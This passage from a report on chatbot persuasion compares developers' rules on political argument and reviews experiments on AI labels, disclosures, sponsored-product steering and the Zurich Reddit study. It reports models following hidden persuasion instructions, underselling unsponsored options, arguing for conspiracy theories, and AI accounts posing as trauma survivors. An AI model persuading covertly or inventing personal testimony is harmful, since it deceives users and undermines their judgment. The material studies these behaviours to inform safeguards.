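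Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that this leaves out half of Mill's argument. If people should choose freely because they know their own situation best, the case for freedom weakens once an AI system knows it better. But Mill also thought that people develop judgment by using it. Someone who accepts a Choice Engine's advice about a car may get a better car, but she hasn't practised weighing the trade-offs. The more she relies on the system, the worse her judgment becomes by comparison, and the more sensible it seems to keep relying on the system.

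Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams taken without it. This begins to answer McKenna's question about how people might lose the ability to think for themselves, although schoolwork differs greatly from political judgment and the result is weak evidence about adults over many years. An argument about rent control, unlike a bare recommendation, gives the tenant reasons to weigh, but she can avoid weighing them by asking the chatbot which side is right.

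## What should a chatbot argue for, and what do developers allow?

If a tenant asks a chatbot which side is right about rent control, the answer depends largely on rules its developer has chosen. No single rule gives good results for every request, so the leading developers combine several. Their models usually give balanced answers when an ordinary user asks about politics, but will argue whichever side a deployer assigns, sometimes without telling the user.

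### Five rules and four requests

A developer could adopt at least five different rules about what its chatbot argues for. Four requests show where each of them runs into trouble:

- A father wants help planning his baby's medical appointments, and mentions that he will skip the measles vaccine because it causes autism. Large studies have found no such link.
- A student asks whether abortion is wrong.
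- A tenants' union asks for a newspaper opinion piece, or op-ed, in favour of rent control.
- A man says he has decided to kill himself and asks the chatbot not to talk him out of it.

The table shows what a chatbot would do if it followed one rule and nothing else.

| Rule | Vaccine myth | Abortion | Op-ed | Planned suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to change minds | Gives the evidence without pressing it | Describes the main views | Declines, if readers' minds count | Does not try to dissuade him |
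| Argue only when asked | Lets the mistake pass | Takes a side if she wants it to | Writes it | Does not try to dissuade him |
| Give each side its strongest case | Also makes a case for the myth | Makes both cases | Adds the case against | Also makes a case for suicide |
| Argue unasked only for well-established facts | Corrects the mistake | Corrects factual errors only | Writes it | Can say that many people recover |
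| Refuse some conclusions | Will not defend the myth, if it is on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Will not support his plan |

A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people has good reason to prefer the first rule, because nobody can then accuse it of steering its users. But accurate information changes minds too. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds. If the father asked about the vaccine, it would have to hide the studies most likely to convince him. The rule can therefore only forbid *trying* to change minds, and people can seldom tell from a transcript full of good evidence whether the chatbot was trying to do so.

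If a chatbot argues only when asked, the user chooses whether to hear an argument and knows that she is hearing one side. She also gets the skilful advocate Mill wanted people to have. However, the people who most need to hear an argument may not ask for it. The father doesn't know he is mistaken, and the man has asked for silence. And if a deployer's request counts, the landlords' association can ask for an argument in the tenant's place without her knowledge.

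Mill would probably have liked the third rule best, since he wanted people to hear both sides. The rule works well for the question about abortion, on which people who accept the same facts still disagree, but badly for the one about the vaccine, because two equally polished cases make the evidence look evenly divided.

Stray proposes a test of whether an answer is fair to each side, which he calls "maximum equal approval". The same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Suppose a chatbot drafts three answers for the student. The first draft has the approval of 85% of supporters of abortion rights and 55% of opponents. The second has the approval of 65% of each group, and the third has the approval of 40% of each. The second draft is best by Stray's test because it has the higher approval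 of the two drafts that both sides approve of equally, even though the first has a higher average.

This test works only after someone has decided that a topic is controversial and identified its sides. If people who believe the vaccine myth count as a side, an accurate answer will fail the test.

The fourth rule handles the father's mistake well. The conspiracy experiments support the rule, since people often changed their minds when a chatbot gave them accurate counterevidence. But it is hard to decide which facts are well established. Most academic economists reject the belief that rent control is beneficial, but "beneficial" combines a prediction about the supply of flats with a judgment about whose interests matter most. Economists have special authority only over the prediction, so their agreement alone doesn't justify having a chatbot correct any tenant who expresses the belief.

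Refusing to argue for some conclusions can prevent irreversible harm. If a chatbot gave the man arguments for suicide and he acted on them, he could never hear the other side. But a longer list of forbidden conclusions faces Mill's objection to deciding a question for other people. Refusal is also not enough for the man, who needs someone to try to change his mind and bring in people who can help.

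His case is the hardest for anyone who thinks a chatbot should argue only with permission. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge supports an exception, because Mill let an official hold back someone too agitated to think properly. A chatbot can only talk, so it interferes with the man much less than physically holding him back would.

A reasonable policy would therefore set different rules for different requests. The chatbot would present contested questions evenly, correct clear factual mistakes, write one-sided pieces for people who want them, and try to dissuade someone whose life is in danger. Most of the disagreement would then be about which questions are contested, and whoever decides that has considerable influence.

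### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, contained the first of the five rules almost word for word. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it among the defaults as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to say that this contradicts the scientific consensus and, if the user persisted, to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI admitted that it found it hard to draw the line between giving people facts and persuading them.

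Mowshowitz objected that it is good when information changes someone's mind. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* added that institutions often present "both sides" to avoid looking biased, but that this isn't good enough when the stakes are high. The reader wanted models to distinguish sharply between facts and values, and developers have since tried to make them do roughly that.

OpenAI dropped the rule in February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says its models should instead avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, be objective by default, and be willing to explore a topic from any perspective. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* says steering includes selectively emphasising or leaving out viewpoints. Deployers may give a model a specialised role but may not have it pretend to be neutral while pushing an agenda. OpenAI can restrict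 access for those who break its policies.

The 2024 rule was about whether a model tried to persuade anyone, while the 2025 rules are about whose aims it serves and how openly it does so. The 2025 rules permit the tenants' op-ed and forbid the landlords' hidden instruction, so they follow the distinction between overt and covert persuasion fairly closely.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, lists another rule from this version, which bars the model from helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views". OpenAI allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not writing that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a paragraph to convince a Latina mother in Texas to support trade unions, and the model should decline to target her and offer a general argument instead.

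This rule restricts the wrong thing if the aim is to limit how far chatbots change people's opinions. In the large British experiments, giving chatbots personal information made them only slightly more persuasive, and telling them to give facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness much more. The rule is easier to defend with Mitchell's point that showing each audience different arguments can mislead people about what a campaign stands for.

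OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to train models for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the product that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI is in effect promising not to resemble Mill's gambling-house owner, who profits from what he encourages, though outsiders cannot easily check how a company trains its models.

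OpenAI makes its firmest promises only about its own products. In its October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) rules out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation in any product. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through its own hidden instructions. Other deployers must follow OpenAI's usage policies, and are encouraged but not required to follow the ChatGPT principles.

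Objectivity is also only a default. OpenAI says it should not drift because of hints in a conversation, but an explicit instruction from a user or deployer can override it. OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Users notice when a chatbot refuses too many requests, so competition may well discourage that, but it does much less to discourage a slant they can't see.

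The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It organises its guidance around five values, including human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

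Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a chatbot should not treat its prediction of what a person would endorse after reflection as that person's decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them think, but it should leave the decision to them. This largely accepts Jones and Bergen's objection to relying on such predictions.

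Mowshowitz thinks the new version differs little from the old one in philosophy or practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither models nor readers can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Rent control would be a more useful example than the angry email, because it mixes evidence and values in a way that makes "objectively" hard to interpret. Stray goes further, arguing that objectivity isn't coherent enough to be a useful concept.

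The Spec applies a different rule to each of the four requests. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false premises such as the father's. A model would give the student a balanced account and write the union's op-ed. It would not be bound by the man's request for silence, because users can't override the rule against encouraging self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI extended that guidance to people who show signs of delusions or mania. A model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing their ungrounded beliefs.

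### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more weight on character and virtue. The January 2026 version of the constitution still sets specific limits on persuasion. Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their capacity to reason, and it should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

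The check resembles the view of manipulation as hidden influence and has the same weakness. It catches the landlords' hidden instruction but not a chatbot that openly gives the tenant more claims than she can assess.

Anthropic also wants Claude to help people think better by their own standards and to avoid encouraging dependence they would not endorse on reflection. One reason it gives for care is that Claude talks to so many people that it can influence a society in ways one person can't.

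Anthropic compares Claude's role on contested political issues to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, and it may decline to share a view even when asked. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, as in Anthropic's example of the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it. Claude should also be able to make the best case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. Writing a persuasive essay on request does not count as lying, because both parties know it isn't a sincere statement of Claude's views.

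OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat the four requests similarly. They differ most when the student asks the chatbot what it thinks about abortion. OpenAI's latest rules allow it to take a side, while Anthropic's default leans towards polite refusal. Refusing keeps one company's model from pressing the same view on millions of people, but it denies the student the answer she asked for, and she might prefer to know if the chatbot favors one side.

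In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether its models treat both political sides alike. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and another for an essay against it. A model then graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

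This method suits op-eds well because it tests whether landlords and tenants would get equally good ones. It is less informative about a question such as "does rent control work?", which has no opposing version to compare. The grader was also Anthropic's own model, and most of the topics came from American politics. Stray's method would have people from each side grade the responses, which is slower but doesn't depend on one company's idea of fairness.

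Under Google's published guidelines, its Gemini chatbot should give a balanced account of contested political and moral questions unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint. In 2024 Google also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections. This restriction keeps Gemini from taking sides, but also from helping a voter who asks how to register.

The main public evidence about xAI's rules is the set of instructions it gives Grok. xAI began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa. In July it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed the line after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Users then found that the next version sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering contested questions. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its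 answers on its own analysis, not on the beliefs of Musk or xAI. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI published the instructions, though it couldn't publish what Grok had learned in training in the same way.

### Persuasion in company risk frameworks

Leading developers also publish risk frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024, then removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

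The revised framework covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm also has to be measurable, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who has worked on detecting political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming.

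The experiments give OpenAI's reasoning some support. The effects of a conversation mostly fade, covert argument in everyday use hardly changed opinions, and nobody has shown that chatbots could cause a sudden, society-wide catastrophe through persuasion. But the Spec can't fully replace the old category, because it describes how a model should behave, while the framework committed OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a model could be before releasing it. That measurement matters most for assessing the risk from people who intend to ignore the rules.

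The ban on campaigning also complicates the union's request. The Spec lets a model write a persuasive op-ed for a general audience, but a union that uses the op-ed to lobby the council might break OpenAI's usage policy. A model can seldom distinguish between these uses because it has access only to the request, not to what happens to the text afterwards.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. By its definition, a model reaches the dangerous level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. This is narrower than persuasion in general and excludes ordinary political argument. But "substantially" is vague, and the 2026 comparison with human experts does not settle whether any model has reached that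 level.

Anthropic's October 2024 framework gave a third answer. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough for the company to make commitments about it. That reason is considerably weaker after the experiments of 2025 and 2026, because researchers can now measure the effect of a conversation to within a point or two. They know much less about the effect of years of use.

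### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI's own tests found that its models usually, but not always, follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short conversations testing 225 specific requirements in the Spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test weights every conversation equally, however important or common the situation is. The requests were simple, and none tried to trick the model. The overall score also covers everything from tone to safety, so it is weak evidence about persuasion in particular.

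*SpecEval* (2025) describes an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, which used each developer's own models to judge whether its other models followed its published rules. The reasoning was that a developer's models should at least meet its own standard. Compliance differed by up to 20% between developers.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports on 576 answers that ChatGPT gave to people seeking advice on how to vote in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Judges found that only two endorsed a candidate outright. ChatGPT rarely gave direct voting advice whether its memory of the user was on or off, though answers with memory differed in structure.

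In another study, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) gives the results, which TechCrunch first reported. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Local opinion made only a limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

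These two studies are compatible because the first measured what a model does by default and the second measured what it does when someone insists on an answer. OpenAI lets its model take a side when asked, so GPT's choices did not obviously break a rule. But they show that a model can give balanced answers by default and still favour one party almost every time when pressed. Part of the difference may come from what the models retrieved before answering. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X, Musk's social network, in 41%.

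OpenAI replied that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because the researchers had used an interface for software developers. That is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but developers use the same interface to build their own products. A voting-advice chatbot instructed to "give a clear answer" might behave much more like the model in the second study.

Models also argue readily when a deployer tells them to. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested defended the policy positions they were given, and most of the developers' rules allow this. The eight-week experiment on basic income is more troubling because its chatbots followed a hidden instruction.

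Refusals vary widely between models. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to argue for a theory, while Claude Opus 4.6 followed them despite Anthropic's rule against manipulating people. A researcher's instruction to argue for something false may look legitimate, but a malicious deployer could write the same one.

The developers' rules seem to work best for someone who asks an ordinary political question in a company's own app, and less well for the tenant, whose chatbot follows instructions from the landlords' association.

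### Is any choice neutral?

Choosing what a chatbot will argue for gives its developer power over opinion. If a developer with hundreds of millions of users decides that rent control is a settled question, it can influence more conversations about housing than any newspaper. McKenna's worry about a few companies dominating the supply of arguments applies even if each company chooses its rules in good faith.

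OpenAI partly accepts this objection. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models won't solve the problem, because intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another.

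A common reply is that no choice is neutral, so developers can't avoid having this power. A chatbot that declines to discuss abortion leaves people with whatever they already believe. One that gives both sides has to choose which two positions to present and which to put first. One that obeys every instruction passes the power to deployers, who are often richer and better organised than the people their chatbots talk to. Even the tobacco example favours the freedom of the person asking over the health of future customers.

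This reply is correct, but some kinds of influence are still more objectionable than others. Every referee influences a football match, but some influence it much more than others, and players can reasonably object to one who has bet on the result. A developer that chooses a conclusion for its users takes more power than one that chooses a procedure, such as writing equally good op-eds for both sides. People can accept that procedure without knowing which side it will help, and they can test it by requesting the opposite op-ed and comparing the two, but they can do neither with a rule that the chatbot must treat rent control as harmful.

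Procedures don't remove the power entirely, because they apply only after someone has classified the question. Calling the vaccine myth false and abortion contested is easy to defend. Whether a rent cap would reduce the supply of flats in the tenant's city, or whether a particular war is a genocide, is harder to classify. The answers also depend on the country. An account of abortion that both sides accept in Ireland may not satisfy either side in Texas, so a chatbot used worldwide needs either many standards or one that favours some countries' disagreements over others'.

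Someone other than the developer could make these decisions, but each alternative has a problem. Users could choose among competing chatbots, as Koralus suggests, though many would probably choose one that agrees with them, and the forced choices of Grok and GPT suggest how far apart such chatbots could be. Governments could set the standard, and some have begun to demand neutrality, but they have an obvious interest in what counts as neutral. Panels of citizens from different sides could grade answers, much as Stray proposes. This option seems the most promising for questions that divide people along known lines, but the least useful for new questions, where nobody yet knows what the sides are.

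OpenAI asks the public where it disagrees with the Spec and says it has changed the document in response, but the company still decides what the Spec says. Publishing the rules is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, it lets people tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or what the company intended. A tenant using ChatGPT could compare its answer about rent control with the Spec and complain about a slant. She can't do that with the landlords' chatbot, because the Spec doesn't require the association to publish the instruction that matters most to her.

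## Do disclosures and other safeguards help people judge for themselves?

If the landlords' association had to show the tenant the chatbot's hidden instruction, the chatbot would probably change her mind less. Telling her only that she was talking to an AI would probably make little difference. Experiments support both predictions, but they mostly measure how far people's opinions move, and someone whose opinion moves less hasn't necessarily judged better.

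The tenant could learn four different things about the chatbot:

- **It is an AI.** She could then allow for the mistakes language models tend to make, and stop assuming that experience or conviction lies behind the words.
- **It is trying to persuade her.** She could look for counterarguments and ask what it has left out.
- **Someone is paying for it.** She could consider what the payer stands to gain, as she would if her own landlord were talking.
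- **It knows certain things about her.** She could work out why she is hearing this argument and not another.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o that supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. They did not tell the rest who the author was.

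The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Support rose about 1 point less among people who thought an AI had written the messages than among those who thought a human had, and about as much as among those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although nearly everyone believed the AI label. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the messages were.

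Some earlier studies seemed to find the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But people can think less of a source and still follow it. In another study in the survey, people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use the advice.

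Labels do no better at reducing persuasion in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (July 2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that the chatbot was an AI, and then saw a banner throughout the conversation. Opinions moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it.

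People noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group also said they had talked to an AI, and three in ten of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

A label might matter more to people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human, but the evidence is mixed. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot was more persuasive when people took it for a human, while Boissin and colleagues found no such difference. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels could also matter more for personal, human-sounding messages than for the factual ones they tested.

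### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with the added sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also included the position the chatbot would defend and quotes from the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

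These people said they had argued against the chatbot's points in their heads more often, and they found the conversation more manipulative. They were not noticeably angrier. They also didn't leave sooner, so a shorter conversation doesn't explain the smaller effect.

The card combined several disclosures, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. People might also get used to such cards and stop reading them. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, while a tenant who saw the card could close the window immediately.

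All three groups knew that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy". Opinions in the first two still moved by about 13 points, so knowing that an interested party was behind the chatbot did not protect people much. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, the AI also shifted the views of people who knew it would try to persuade them.

A disclosure that halves persuasion could halve it for good and bad arguments alike, so its benefit would depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the quiz where Claude argued for right and wrong answers, its advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was wrong. If Claude were right half the time, its advice would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. A disclosure that halved both effects would reduce that loss to about 0.7 points, which is little help. If Claude were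 wrong nine times out of ten, the loss would be about 12 points, and the same disclosure would prevent about 6 points of it.

General suspicion is therefore most useful against persuaders who are usually wrong. Researchers could test whether a disclosure improves judgment by repeating the quiz with and without it and checking whether it reduces the harm from bad advice more than the benefit from good advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure this because the policies in their study had no agreed right answers.

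A more detailed form of disclosure points out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people could click to see the flagged words and the hidden aim they might serve. This group's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim.

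This is a very large reduction, but the tool could not yet protect the tenant. It identified the chatbot's tactics from a plan the chatbot had to record before writing each reply, and the landlords' association would not share such a record. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, which is unsurprising given how much philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The experiment also included only manipulative chatbots, so it could not show how often such a tool would turn people against an honest one.

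### Telling people that someone is paying

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers towards sponsored products. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

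The table shows how many people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
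| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. That instruction more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still worked much better than listing sponsored books first, and few people noticed it.

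The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but given the uncertainty in both figures, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. The researchers tested the labels a few weeks after the unlabelled version, with new participants, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

The labels may have failed because of how the chatbots persuaded. They used about 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than the others, and often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives like this. A "Sponsored" label marks the book the chatbot is praising, but doesn't show that the chatbot is underselling the others. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

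After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups, so persuasion changed which book people chose but not how many valued their choice at more than a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

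The fall was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, so they must have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. This could also explain why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card worked better, since it described what the chatbot itself would do. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and many people may have had no reason to resist a sponsored book that was as good as any other.

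Commercial chatbots have so far kept advertisements more separate than this. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the major documented services show labelled advertisements outside the chatbot's answer. It is clearer how a label helps there, because the user can skip the advertisement and still read an answer that nobody has paid to change.

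### Telling people what the chatbot knows about them

There is much less evidence on the fourth kind of disclosure. In the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been receiving readings from their bodies, but their opinions moved towards its position about as often as before. The experiment had only 24 participants, and because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, the lower ratings could also reflect tiredness or boredom.

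Similarly, Matz and colleagues found that matching advertisements to people's personalities worked about as well when people knew about it. Neither study told people which facts about them had shaped a particular argument. The tenant might react more strongly to "you are seeing this because you said you dread moving" than to a general notice about personal data.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without any of these disclosures. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of reply. One was based only on the person's post. Another also used the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts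 and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. The account posted the winning reply after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes. Personalisation again added very little, with personalised replies winning deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. Replies from the specially trained model won deltas 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for human comments.

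These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out those that were later deleted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts won 137 deltas for 1,783 comments overall, or about 8%, which is lower but still well above the human rate. The comparison with human comments was also not randomised, and people may award a public delta partly as a courtesy to someone who made a good point.

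The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April and filed a complaint with the university. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI accounts. No users had agreed to take part, although the researchers had told the model that users had given informed consent. The accounts had posed as a trauma counsellor and a male survivor of sexual assault, among others. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader but judged the harm to be minor and did not oppose publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team then decided not to publish its results.

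Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, in 43% of the comments. They appealed to first-hand experience in 65% and to outside sources in 75%. Earlier studies of human arguments on the forum had found far fewer claims to authority of any kind. An AI model classified the comments, but human checks of its work found few errors.

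An AI label could matter a great deal when a chatbot claims personal experience. If it says it survived an assault, it is giving false testimony, and a label would expose that. A label matters less for a statistic about rents, which is equally good or bad evidence whoever supplies it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their finding may not apply to social media feeds, where people often don't know whether an AI wrote what they are reading.

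Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure would still not be enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Readers would not have learned from a label that the system had analyzed their earlier posts or picked the best of 16 replies.

### Safeguards within the conversation

Other safeguards would change the conversation itself. Making replies shorter and slower has the clearest experimental support, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at a person's length and speed. But people felt they had learned less. A length limit would protect the tenant by giving her less information, whether true or false.

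Attaching a source to each claim would keep the information and make it easier to check. If a link cut each check from a minute to 15 seconds, the tenant could check all 37 claims from a typical conversation in about nine minutes. The link would have to lead to a real page that supports the claim, and language models have often invented references. Genuine sources can also mislead if they cover only one side. Citations can also be used to persuade, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to cite specific studies. None of these experiments compared claims with and without links, so they can't show whether people would click the links.

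Having a second system argue the opposing case would give people evidence that the first left out, and this safeguard comes closest to what Mill wanted. The best evidence for it here is that Costello and colleagues' corrections worked, but people read those corrections already knowing that the first chatbot had misled them. A fairer test would have the two systems argue from the start, without telling people which to trust. Like any rule that gives each side its strongest case, this safeguard is better suited to topics like rent control than to topics like vaccines.

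A pause before a decision would give the tenant time to look things up or talk to a neighbour. Even if the tenant did neither, the pause would weaken the chatbot's influence, because most persuasion fades, but true claims would lose influence along with false ones. The shopping experiment gave people a second chance to decide, and most of those who had kept their book chose to keep it again. But they reconsidered straight away and with new information, so the experiment didn't test the effect of waiting.

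Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests of twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. The most effective short request from the user reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table may help because the model has to present every option in the same way, which makes it harder to undersell some of them. But the tests did not involve human shoppers, and such requests help only users who think to make them.

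### Should labels be compulsory?

In *Something AI Should Tell You*, the philosopher Fisher (2024) argues that social media platforms should label AI-generated content. Fisher concedes that concerns about accuracy justify labels less strongly for text than for images, since developers have reason to make chatbots accurate. But language models make different mistakes from people. A human liar usually has a motive that readers can look for, while a model may invent a reference without one. With a label, readers would know which kind of mistake to expect.

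Fisher also argues for labels in the spirit of Mill. Language models tend to repeat majority opinions, so a public debate full of their text could become narrower without anyone noticing. Labels would help people look for other views. Readers may also want to give a human opinion more weight than a machine's. For example, it matters whether a thousand posts calling for a change to the voting system came from a thousand citizens.

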